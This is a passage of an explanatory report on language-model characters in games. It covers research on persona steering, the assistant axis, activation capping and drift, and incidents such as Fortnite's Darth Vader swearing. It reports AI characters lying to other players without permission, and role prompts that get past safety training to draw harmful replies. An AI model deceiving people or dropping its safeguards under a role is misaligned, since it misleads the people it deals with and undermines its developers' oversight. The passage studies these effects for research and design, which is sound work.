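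### Lying without permission

The Claude characters in Emergence World lied about their credits, and DeepSeek-R1's robot occasionally deceived people. Neither role required lying, unlike a wolf's role in Werewolf. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether characters lie more when their prompt permits it.

Their characters compete in a turn-based game. Each player owns military units and industry, which can be polluting or sustainable. All players draw on a shared biosphere, and if it runs out, everybody loses. A player can attack one other player per turn and wins with the larger army. A winning attacker loses as many units as the defender had, and can then steal one block of industry for each remaining unit. For example, an attacker with five units who beats a defender with two has three left and can steal up to three blocks.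 Attacking a weak neighbour is therefore profitable, especially if the neighbour isn't expecting it.

The researchers ran the game with different combinations of information and permissions. Depending on the version, players could see their neighbours' resources, announce whom they would attack next, see how often others had kept to their announcements, or see the state of the biosphere. Some also received explicit permission to lie. For comparison, the researchers also ran the game with players that followed fixed rules instead of using a language model.

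Players deceived one another even without permission. With permission they did so more often, mostly by bluffing and diversion, but direct backstabbing didn't increase much. A designer therefore can't rely on leaving lying out of the instruction to prevent it. A prompt without permission to lie doesn't mention lying at all, just as Marta's doesn't mention theft. Testing whether a rule helps would require a third version that forbids lying.

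Some changes to the information players received also mattered. When players could see the current state of the biosphere, they lied less and used up less of it. Announcing attacks made it less likely that everyone would lose, although the players kept fighting. When players could see their neighbours' resources, they attacked more, but the biosphere lasted better and more players survived alongside one another. Because showing the state of the biosphere reduced lying without any change to the role, a designer with a dishonest merchant might need to change the world state in the prompt rather than the merchant's personality.

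The researchers also deceived the players by telling them that using sustainable energy would regenerate the biosphere, when it only slows the damage. They call this gaslighting and chose it to imitate misleading environmental claims. The results therefore describe misinformed players, who may take risks or make promises because they expect the biosphere to recover.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a lie. Players can see how well others' past announcements match their later attacks, but a mismatch could also be a change of mind. If a player announces an attack on a weak neighbour, and the neighbour builds a large army before the next turn, calling off the attack is sensible, but it would look like a bluff to anyone comparing the announcement with the action. Freezing the game between the announcement and the attack would help to tell the two apart, because a player who still attacked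 someone else couldn't be reacting to new events.

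## What a role instruction changes inside the model

Comparing two versions of a role instruction can show that a line changes a character's behaviour, but not how. Marta's instruction covers guests, ale and bills, yet it affects what she does about a thief. One explanation starts from how developers train language models. Other researchers have looked for an explanation by studying the numbers a model computes while it plays a role.

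### Continuing the story

A language model learns to continue text. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that when a model receives a description of a character, it continues as someone who fits the description might. It draws on the characters in its training text, including those in novels, screenplays and biographies.

Marta's three lines fit many kinds of innkeeper, including one who hides behind the counter, one who calls the watch, and a former pirate who throws knives. Once the scene includes a hooded stranger, a cash box and a bread knife, an adventure story becomes more likely, and so does an innkeeper who fights. Shanahan and colleagues give similar examples from chatbots. A conversation that resembles a love triangle can lead a model to play the rejected lover, and one about a threatened AI can lead it to play the machine that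 turns on humans.

Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without first choosing an object. If the player has it regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object. Similarly, the model doesn't determine whether Marta is violent until it writes her turn. The missing finger that switched hands in Huang and colleagues' game is a small example of this effect. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden record of the object would fix the problem. In a game, the world state and stored memories can serve as that record.

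The account makes some predictions that a designer can check:

- If the designer reruns a scene, the character should vary most where its description is silent.
- Props and setting should affect behaviour as well as personality does, because they suggest a kind of story.
- A short description should lose influence as dialogue accumulates, because the model continues the whole text.

The account fits the unintended violence that Stojanov and colleagues reported under short prompts, but it would also fit the opposite result. If Marta had offered the thief an ale, we could have said that the model was playing her as an innkeeper from a comedy. The account is better at explaining behaviour than predicting it because we have no way to tell in advance which story the model will follow.

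The account is also partly a metaphor. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model contains anything that corresponds to these possible characters. They wrote about base models, which have only learned to predict text, and they say it is unclear how well the account applies after the further training that turns a base model into a polite assistant. The characters in the simulated towns ran on models that had received that training.

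### Finding a trait in the activations

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every word or part of a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's persona vectors, a method from 2025, look for a pattern in these numbers that goes with a trait such as flattery or a bad temper. *Persona Matters* (2026), which applied the method to models that write and grade short answers, followed these steps:

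1. Write instructions that ask for the trait and instructions that ask for its opposite, in five versions each.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have another model score the answers, and discard any that score below 50 out of 100 for showing the requested trait or for coherence.
4. Average the activations for each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

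```
trait direction = average activations with the trait
                − average activations with its opposite
```

Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. Marta's hot-tempered answers average (5, 2) and her calm ones average (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number changes with her temper. If her next reply averages (4, 7), its first number is closer to the hot-tempered average, and a program could detect this without reading her words. Real models produce thousands of numbers per layer, and a trait direction usually involves many of them.

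Researchers can also use the same direction to change the trait, which they call steering. Subtracting 2 from Marta's first number while the model writes should make her calmer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes adding a scaled direction at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering doesn't change the model's learned weights, so the effect ends when the program stops adding the numbers.

A change to one trait may also affect others. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that the directions for different personality traits are not independent. If pride and temper overlap in a model, telling Marta to be proud of her ale could also make her more irritable, even though the instruction doesn't mention temper. Nobody has measured this effect for an innkeeper character. Steering is also an imperfect substitute for a role instruction. Li and colleagues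 gave models the same personalities by prompt and by steering, and the two methods had different effects on how often the models gave unsafe replies.

### How far a role is from the assistant

A chatbot's usual character, the helpful assistant, is itself a role. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to this character when a model plays someone else. Three of the paper's five authors work at Anthropic, but the models came from other companies: Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, and Qwen 3 32B.

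Lu and colleagues had each of three models play 275 roles. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, then averaged the model's activations. They then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from evaluators, consultants and reviewers at one end to ghosts, bards and tricksters at the other. The models' ordinary behaviour, with no role to play, was almost at the consultants' end. They call the direction from the average role to this ordinary behaviour the assistant axis.

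Steering a model away from its assistant persona made it more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. After some steering, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. A steered model told to be a debugger gave its name as Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience. The role instructions didn't include any of these details. Stronger steering often made the models' replies mystical and theatrical.

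Base models also have something like this axis. When Lu and colleagues steered two of them towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This partly resolves the doubt about whether the role-play account still applies after further training, because it suggests that developers built the assistant largely from characters already present in the base model.

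Role-play also made the models much more likely to answer harmful questions. Between 0.5% and 4.5% of replies were harmful without a role instruction, compared with between 65.3% and 88.5% with one chosen to get around the model's training. But the roles included a violent extremist and a human trafficker, so much of the harm came from models doing what they were told to do.

Another of their experiments is closer to Marta's case. The model took on one of the 275 roles, answered an unrelated question, and then received a harmful one, such as how to run a successful ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also mattered. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons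 gave more harmful replies.

Playing a role such as a ghost can move a model away from the character that developers trained to refuse questions about ransomware, even though the role is unrelated to the topic. This is the most direct evidence here that role text affects conduct it doesn't mention, though the model only answered a question and didn't attack anyone.

### Limiting the activations

Lu and colleagues then tried to keep the models near the assistant with a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, a program scores the activations by how far they lie towards the assistant end of the axis, and intervenes only if the score is too low:

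```
if score < minimum:
    activations = activations + (minimum − score) × assistant axis
```

The axis is scaled to length 1 here. In the two-number example, suppose the first number measured closeness to the assistant and the minimum were 3. A reply at (1, 7) would move to (3, 7), while a reply at (4, 7) would stay at (4, 7). The researchers set the minimum near the average for ordinary assistant answers and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

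*Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a summary of the research, gives the percentages of harmful replies to the 1,100 prompts that combined a role with a harmful question:

| Model | Before capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% |

The rates of harmful replies fell by about half, which matches the "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's post, though the paper's text gives nearly 60%. A third or more of the replies were still harmful. The capped models did about as well as before on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum partly by their results on these same tests, so the benefit could be smaller with new prompts.

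Capping is a problem for games because it can stop criminal characters from acting like criminals. When Qwen played a broker who arranges insider trading, the capped version kept the role but refused requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A studio would want to keep each character near its own role, but Lu and colleagues only tested keeping models near the assistant.

### How a character drifts

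Persona drift in a game is a character's gradual departure from its role instruction. Lu and colleagues studied a related kind, in which a model with no role instruction departs from its default assistant persona. For each of four subjects, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when discussing coding and mostly did so when discussing writing, but they moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

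The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the position depends mostly on what the user has just written, so a different kind of message can bring the model back. Without capping, the insider-trading broker moved further from the assistant when the user asked about his background. Requests for practical explanations moved him closer again, until he refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns.

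Marta could therefore drift in either direction. A player who keeps asking about her dead husband may make her increasingly dramatic, while one who asks for step-by-step brewing instructions may make her sound like a helpful assistant. Both are guesses based on conversations unrelated to inns.

The effect of a role instruction can also fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to Lu and colleagues, the 2024 study attributed such drift to "attention decay", in which the model gives less weight to the opening instruction as the conversation grows.

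Newer models also drift, some much faster than others. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations for drift in long coding sessions. A closer look at when drift begins found that some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations stayed stable, but theirs lasted at most 15 turns and the two studies measured drift differently, so the results may not conflict. In *ContextEcho*, a single reminder of the intended manner largely reset the drift, while condensing the earlier part of the session didn't reliably do so.

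A model can stop playing a character when it loses the role instruction, even if it still has the character's history. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an agent that had been playing "Paul" on the chat service Discord and lost its role set-up. The earlier conversation still contained the persona, but when the user sent an ordinary greeting, the agent treated Paul as somebody else and denied that it could talk to the user through Discord. This was a single incident, so it shows only that such a failure can happen. Similarly, if a harness dropped the ROLE block from Marta's prompt and kept her memories, the model might talk about Marta instead of speaking as her.

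### Training under a role instruction

So far, the model itself has stayed the same while the text or the activations changed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training a model under a role instruction can have longer-lasting effects. OpenAI was investigating its own product, and the post gives percentages without the underlying counts.

One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy". Its instruction described a playful, wise mentor and included this line: "You must undercut pretension through playful use of language." The published parts don't mention goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase with GPT-5.4. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per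 response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction explained only part of this. During training, a reward signal scored the model's answers for how well they fitted the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks that used the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that didn't. The answers with these words scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Training therefore taught the model to use goblins to be playful.

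The habit then spread to users who had never chosen Nerdy. As mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training with the Nerdy instruction, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from one condition to the other. It also describes how the habit could reinforce itself: developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, so a later round of training can teach the model its own verbal tic. The company found many goblins and gremlins in such data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

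OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress these mentions.

The parallel rise with and without the instruction is good evidence of transfer, but a training run without the creature-friendly reward would have tested the explanation more directly. The case also doesn't show that a role instruction alone can spread a habit. Writing Marta's prompt doesn't change the model, so it can't spread her pride in her ale to Hale. If the studio trained one model for all its characters and rewarded Marta's jokes about ale, Hale might start making them too.

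### From one conversation to a room full of characters

Most of these measurements come from conversations between one model and one user, who is often played by another model. Lu and colleagues' models were also much less capable than frontier models, and they ran without step-by-step reasoning. We are therefore making an inference when we apply the results to a town of characters, even where the mechanism seems likely to be the same.

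Lu and colleagues' finding about the latest message plausibly applies to games, where that message often comes from another character. If Hale bursts in shouting about murder, his words may pull Marta away from her usual manner. The two could push each other further from their roles, or Marta's calm could bring Hale back to his. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites one study of several agents in which instructions that encouraged debate made their personas less stable, but the study involved a discussion, not a game.

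A researcher could test this by running the inn scene on an open model and recording both characters' activations after every turn. Replacing Hale's shouting with a neutral remark in half of the runs would show how much of the change in Marta's activations came from the shouting. Recording her actions as well would show whether a change in her activations makes her more likely to pick up the knife.

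## What happened in released games

Outsiders can't record the activations of a character in a commercial game, and they can rarely read its role instruction. They have to rely on clips that players share, companies' statements about their own products, press reports and a few studies of players. These sources can establish that a character did something, but they are much weaker evidence of how often or why. However, they do show how characters behave with real players, some of whom deliberately look for things the designer overlooked.

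### Darth Vader's first morning

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader, the villain of the Star Wars films, to Fortnite, an online game in which players fight until one player or team remains. A team that recruited him could talk with him aloud. According to Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote his replies and a model from ElevenLabs voiced them. The ElevenLabs model copied the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. His family had approved the copy.

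Darth Vader went live in Fortnite at 7 a.m. Eastern time, according to PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025). By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which a streamer swore at Vader while asking what he ate, and Vader swore back. About 40 minutes later, another clip showed Vader using a homophobic slur that a player had indirectly prompted him to say. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had released a fix for the swearing.

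In PC Gamer's transcription of the first incident, Vader repeats the player's language and adds that "such vulgarity does not become you". Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes this as cursing back, but apart from the swear word, the line is roughly what a designer would want Vader to say. A program that checked his text for swear words before it reached the voice model could have stopped the line without changing his personality.

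Epic told Game File that its team had built instructions and filters to prevent replies that broke its rules or might harm players. Someone who looked through the game's code found bans on sexual language, politics, negative body image, human trafficking and other subjects. Vader would also leave the squad if a player kept trying to make him break its rules, and children could talk to him only if a parent switched the feature on. He therefore had more protection than most of the academic designs Mian and colleagues reviewed, which had no guardrail during play. But banning subjects doesn't necessarily stop him from swearing in a conversation about food.

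Epic responded to both clips and didn't dispute either, which is good evidence that Vader made these remarks. It said that the slur was a reply to something in the player's prompt and that Vader should no longer respond that way. Epic didn't say in either statement whether it had changed the role instruction, the filters or both, so we can't tell from the fix which of them had failed.

The timing of the fix and the type of slur are less certain. GamesRadar's *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* quotes Epic as saying that the fix came within 30 minutes of the swearing. In PC Gamer's timeline, nearly three hours passed between the clip and the announcement, but Epic could have released the fix well before announcing it. OECD's *Fortnite AI Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions racist slurs, while PC Gamer and Game File describe an anti-gay one. The news reports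 are the better source because the OECD entry's summary is labeled as AI-generated.

Newsday reports that the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, filed a charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary, alleging that the company had replaced actors' work with AI-generated voices without giving notice or a chance to bargain. The complaint was unrelated to Vader's swearing. In a statement, SAG-AFTRA supported the right of members and their estates to control digital copies of their voices, but it wanted to negotiate terms for uses that replace the actors who had previously imitated Vader in games.

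### Why clips don't give a failure rate

The Vader clips don't establish how often the character failed, because they show a few failures but not the total number of conversations in which one could have happened. They also came largely from people who were trying to make him misbehave. On the day of the release, Game File described the internet as "loaded with people testing what they can make Vader say".

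Suppose 10,000 players each try once to get a character to say a slur. If one attempt in 5,000 works, there is about an 86% chance that at least one player succeeds. If one in ten works, about 1,000 players succeed, but most of their clips look alike and reporters write about the first few. News coverage could be much the same in both cases, even though the second character is 500 times easier to break. Neither success rate would measure how the character behaves with players who only want advice on where to go next.

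Clips also spread because they are funny or shocking. In one popular clip, Vader asks a player whether a nearby Jeep Wrangler, an in-game advertisement, is disappointing. Bad tactical advice would probably not have spread as far, though it might matter more to the player who followed it. A short clip can also leave out the conversation that led to the remark.

To calculate a failure rate, a studio would have to sample conversations at random, decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and count provoked and unprovoked failures separately. Outsiders can't do this, and even the studio may lack the data. Other developers now build LLM characters in Fortnite, and Epic Games says it receives a text log when a player reports one but doesn't otherwise store transcripts. This protects players' privacy, but it leaves Epic with only the reported conversations, which are no more typical than viral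 ones. Epic could count how often its filters block a reply, but that would leave out everything the filters miss.

### Pregnancies, puzzles and ketchup

Where Winds Meet is a multiplayer martial-arts game set in China around the start of the Song dynasty. Players can type or speak to some of its NPCs, which appear to run on language models. The game had about 190,000 simultaneous players on Steam when PC Gamer reported on these characters in *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs*.

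In *Where Winds Meet*, one player convinced an NPC called Zhao Dali that the player's character was pregnant with his child. The player then demanded child support, and the story ended in a death. Wccftech's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* traces the account to a post on the game's Reddit forum. Dastoor reports in *Where Winds Meet Players Are Now Flirting With AI NPCs* that another player persuaded a character that they had solved a puzzle just by saying so.

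The puzzle is the more useful case for a designer because a game normally records whether a player has solved a puzzle. If the harness had included "puzzle unsolved" in the world state, the character would have had a reason to doubt the player. The game probably had no such record of a pregnancy. Zhao Dali could have denied everything, but the model could only have based a denial on the conversation so far.

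It's also debatable whether the pregnancy was a failure. The character went along with a story the player had started, as an improvising actor would. Going along with players makes a character entertaining, but a poor judge of whether they have solved a puzzle. PC Gamer's writer had seen nothing in the game as bad as the Vader incident, and Wccftech's writer called the feature the best in the game.

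In a third case, a character slipped out of its era without being tricked. When a player asked about a dish, the NPC suggested ketchup, which Gamepressure points out didn't exist in the Song dynasty. The same player then tried to make the character break from its historical setting by raising a problem with a language code, but ran into limits the developers had set. Gamepressure also reports that characters send weekly gifts to players who help them, and quotes someone who was surprised to enjoy giving the characters life advice.

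The reports on this game are weaker evidence than those on Vader. They retell players' posts, and several probably describe the same pregnancy, so four articles may cover fewer than four cases. The role instructions are not public, so we can't tell whether Zhao Dali's included any family history or whether the cook's included the story's time period.

### The man who wanted to get back to his wife

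In 2023, the voice company Replica Studios released a modified version of the technology demo *The Matrix Awakens* in which players could walk through a city and talk to anyone in it. The FPS Review's *New Matrix Awakens Unreal Engine Demo Lets Players Talk to NPCs* explains that players spoke into a microphone and that the characters could run on language models from OpenAI or other companies.

Some of the characters reacted with distress when they were told they weren't real. Futurism's *Take the Bot Pill* repeats several of their lines from a New York Times article. One male character said he needed to escape the simulation and get back to his wife, and added, "Can't you see I'm in distress?" A female character asked whether she was real.

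These lines fit Shanahan and colleagues' account of role-play very well. The setting came from a famous story in which people learn that their world is fake, and the player acted out the scene in which somebody tells them. A model continuing this story will probably write a frightened or disbelieving reply, so the lines are weak evidence that the model had discovered anything about its situation. *Linguistic Simulacra* (You, 2024), a master's thesis on the demo, also connects the characters' language to the films' questions about virtual and actual worlds.

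It is harder to explain the wife without seeing the role instruction. If the instruction described a devoted husband, his wish to get home came from it, and only the new threat came from the player. If it didn't, the model invented the wife, as the steered models in Lu and colleagues' experiments invented birthplaces and careers. Running the same characters in an ordinary city unconnected to the Matrix would show how much of the distress came from the setting.

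The public could download the demo, so it is better evidence than a company's edited trailer. But the quotations come from a few conversations that a journalist found striking, and language models have changed so much since 2023 that the demo is now mainly of historical interest.

### What players enjoyed

The news reports over-represent embarrassing moments, so they are a poor guide to whether people like playing with LLM characters. Asking players directly is better, though it has biases too. Cox and Ooi (2024) analysed the content of players' feedback on Vaudeville, a detective game in which players question LLM characters. This kind of analysis can identify what players praise and what annoys them, but not what share of all players felt that way, because people who write feedback tend to have strong opinions.

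In another 2024 study, *Player-Driven Emergence in LLM-Driven Game Narrative*, Peng, Quaye and colleagues had 28 people play a text adventure with a mystery to solve and characters that ran on GPT-4. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn the game logs into maps of each player's story. Players reached events that weren't in the original narrative and that the researchers thought could be fun. The players who created the most of these events tended to like exploring and experimenting in games.

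The same freedom led to Zhao Dali's imaginary child. Stopping characters from accepting anything the script doesn't mention would prevent that story, but would also remove many of the additions that Peng and colleagues valued. A compromise would be to let players invent personal history but not anything the game tracks, such as money, deaths and solved puzzles.

The largest of these studies is about Dead Meat, a murder mystery from the studio Meaning Machine in which players can ask a woman suspected of killing her husband anything they like. Bristol Digital Game Lab's *Recap* (2025) describes playtests that the lab ran with the studio in spring 2025. The studio also led the wider research project, so it was helping to study its own product. According to CoSTAR Foresight Lab's *Meaning Machine*, the studio fine-tunes its language models (trains them further) for the characters' dialogue,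 so the characters don't depend on a role instruction alone.

The University of Bristol (2026) reports that 95% of players enjoyed the game, 97% found it rewarding, and 75% felt that it let them express themselves or make meaningful choices, with similar results across different types of player. According to PC Gamer's *Company that makes generative AI-powered NPCs*, 68 people took part, so 75% is 51 people. The article's headline mocks the studio's involvement, and its writer found the characters' delivery uncanny.

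Results this positive suggest that most players didn't find the characters broken or boring. But they don't separate what players thought of the characters from what they thought of the rest of the game. A player can enjoy interrogating a murder suspect because the mystery is good or because talking to a game is new. It would help to give half the players a version with scripted answers and to ask people again after 20 hours. Meaning Machine's press release, *New Study Challenges Industry Skepticism Around AI NPCs* (2026), calls the results preliminary.

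An online library's summary of the University of Bristol material says the game kept mental demand low, but the score it reports, 64.7 on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, is above the midpoint of the usual 0 to 100 scale. The summary also puts enjoyment at 96%, while the university puts it at 95%. The difference may be due to rounding, since 65 of 68 people is 95.6%.

### A teammate in a firefight

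Zhao Dali's mistakes don't harm the player, but a confused teammate can make the player lose the match. PUBG Ally is an LLM character that fights alongside a human in Krafton's shooter PUBG: Battlegrounds. It faces the problem Ahn and colleagues described in Minecraft, where a character agreed to hand over a pickaxe and then wandered off.

According to NVIDIA's interview with Krafton's team, one program turns the player's speech into text, a small language model with 2 billion parameters interprets the text along with what is happening in the game, and another program speaks the reply. Krafton designed the character to cooperate, adapt and remember the player between sessions. NVIDIA supplies the technology, so both companies are interested parties. The models run on the player's computer alongside the game's graphics, and tbreak's *PUBG’s New AI Teammate Is Live* says players needed a GeForce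 RTX graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory.

The public could try the character, named Ella, for two weeks from 17 June 2026. NVIDIA says this beta was meant to collect feedback from players. TechRadar (2026) was not impressed so far, but that is one outlet's first impression. The companies describe what Ella was meant to do, but none of these accounts measures how well she coordinated with anyone.

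Win rates, the usual measure for a shooter, would not have helped much either, because every team in the mode consisted of one person and an AI teammate, Ella. To find out whether she helps, Krafton could have the same people play with Ella, with a conventional scripted bot and with a human stranger, against the same kind of opponents. It could also count how often she carried out a request she had agreed to.

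### Instructions, players and guardrails

Three causes could explain the failures in these games. The role instruction may be poor, in which case the character should sometimes fail even with players who mean no harm. Players may have deliberately tried to break the character. A guardrail may be missing or incomplete, so that a bad reply reaches the player whatever caused it. These causes often combine, and an outsider can usually see only the players' attempts to break the character.

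| Case | Provoked by players? | What is known of the instructions and guardrails | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vader's swearing and slur | Yes | Some prohibitions found in the code; filters that didn't stop the remarks | Provocation and an incomplete guardrail |
| A false pregnancy | Yes | Instructions not public; some limits | Provocation; the role of the instructions is unknown |
| An unsolved puzzle accepted as solved | Yes | Instructions not public | Provocation, and probably no check against the game's records |
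| Ketchup in the Song dynasty | Apparently not | Instructions not public | Cannot be assigned |
| Distress about the simulation | Yes | Instructions not known | Cannot be assigned beyond the player's prompt and the setting |

The ketchup mistake looks most like a fault in a role instruction, since the player had only asked about food. But the instruction may have stated the period clearly, and the model may not have known when ketchup was invented. In that case, a better instruction would do little to help.

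It is also hard to tell what caused another of Vader's replies. He told a player, who claimed to have asked whether he spoke Spanish, that the language was useful for smugglers and had minimal strategic value. Epic had said that Vader would speak only English. As Game File suggests, that may explain why he dismissed the question, but it doesn't explain his contemptuous tone. Epic may have told him to be contemptuous without saying what he shouldn't show contempt for, or the model may have picked up the contempt from the films. If the role instruction were published, it would probably show which explanation is right.

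Most of these cases involved a player talking to a single character, so they add little to what is known about failures that spread from one character to another, as happened in Kotoko AI's multiplayer game.

### Epic's rules for other people's characters

After Vader, Epic set out to build a tool that would let other developers make LLM characters for Fortnite. Aftermath's *Unreal's AI Demo Had No Point* describes an early demonstration with Mr. Buttons, a character whose goal was to get the player to push a button and who drew on "facts" written in ordinary language. Epic released an experimental version of the tool in April 2026. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) explains that developers write the role instruction and Epic adds its own safety layers on top of the model, which is now Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

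Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) forbids characters designed to give medical or mental health guidance, and characters that act as a date or romantic partner. Developers may not try to bypass Epic's safety systems, and a character must suit the age rating of the game it appears in. The general rules, which also apply, allow occasional mild profanity but no sexual expletives or hateful language, so Vader's two remarks would break them. Developers who break the rules for these characters can lose their accounts.

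These rules mostly deal with what a developer intends. A developer who writes three careless lines about an innkeeper breaks none of them, and must rely on Epic's safety layers if the innkeeper starts swearing. Epic has reduced this risk for its own characters. In July 2026 it added set voices and personas for 36 of them, according to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026). The voices use recordings from professional actors who agreed to this. Epic Games' *Fortnite Ecosystem v41.30*, the notes for the release that opened publishing to developers, says that some characters are now locked to those personas, so developers can't rewrite them. Epic Games' parental controls also include a setting that lets parents decide whether a child may talk to AI characters.

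The tool can also address the problem of the unsolved puzzle. A developer can update the prompt during play with facts such as the player's statistics, and can have the character return a structured value that triggers an event. In Epic's example, a player who wants to enter a tournament may have to reach a certain level and persuade a character that they are worthy before the castle gates open. The game can check the player's level itself. If the developer leaves that check to the character, then, as with Zhao Dali's fatherhood, a player could probably talk the character into accepting a false claim and opening the gates.

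## Testing characters before release

Players got the Darth Vader character to swear within 90 minutes of its release. Studios can look for such failures beforehand, but there is no standard test. Mian and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on LLM characters and found that they used incompatible scales to score the characters, and that 16 didn't compare their characters with anything. Developers therefore have to combine several methods, starting with the cheapest.

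| Test | What it measures | Who or what judges | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character, set questions | Whether it keeps to its role and knowledge | A model or human raters | Persistent players, other characters |
| Simulated players | Whether provocation makes it break a rule | A model that people have checked | Tricks the simulated players don't try |
| Groups with varied casts | Harm that arises between characters | The game's log | Combinations nobody ran |
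| Long runs | Drift from the role | A comparison with the character at the start | Rare failures, since each run is expensive |
| Trials with people | Enjoyment, and failures players notice | The players | Rare failures |

### One character at a time

The simplest way to test a character is to ask it set questions and score the answers. Testers could ask Marta about things she should know, such as the price of a room, and things she can't know, such as how a telephone works. *Thinking in Character* (2025) describes a large test of this kind, CharacterBench, which has 22,859 human-annotated samples. Among other things, it scores whether characters stay within set boundaries and whether their morals remain stable.

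Scoring rules can reward the wrong behaviour. *RMTBench* (2025) gives its top consistency mark only to answers that make full use of the character's background and use catchphrases appropriately. A judge applying that rule might reward the Australian suspect for his excessive slang. The benchmark's safety question is whether an answer contains, among other things, crime, antisocial behaviour or uncivil language. A convincing pirate would fail it, and so would an innkeeper who started behaving like a pirate, so the question doesn't separate harmful behaviour that the character was instructed to show from harmful behaviour that it wasn't.

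A single score combining role-play and safety would hide the conflict between them. In *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B, a 2024 model, on data containing between 0% and 50% villain dialogue. As the share of villain dialogue rose, role-play scores improved and safety scores fell.

Human and model judges can disagree about what a character is allowed to know. *LegalWorld* (2026) compared human and model ratings of how well characters in simulated legal cases kept to their roles. The ratings were within one point of each other 92.8% of the time for lawyers, but only 56.7% for clients. The human raters accepted clients who sounded legally informed, while the model rated them as overstepping their role. A developer can avoid some of these disputes by listing, before the test, what each character knows.

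### Checking the judge

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges can recognise who is speaking, which is a more basic task. They took short exchanges from novels, screenplays and instructional videos, named the first speaker, and asked models to pick the second from four or five candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for human participants.

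In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone replies to Harry by name. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron 10%, because the reply sounded too measured for Ron.

The percentages exaggerate how often a judge would make this mistake in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only exchanges for which another model had put no more than 50% confidence in the right answer, about a quarter of the original set. The 20 human participants saw a different selection, drawn from cases that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. A game's log also names every speaker, but a judge that relies too much on tone could still mark Marta down for staying calm during a robbery.

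In more recent comparisons, model judges agree more closely with people. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. Results still vary by task. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) had three models judge role-play and measured their agreement at 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their average scores still ranked answers much as people did.

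A model judge is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of Marta over many conversations than for deciding whether she failed in one of them. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025) tests a judge by giving it two dialogues that differ only in the last message and checking whether it picks the right one. Developers can use the same format to test a judge on their own game.

### Simulated players

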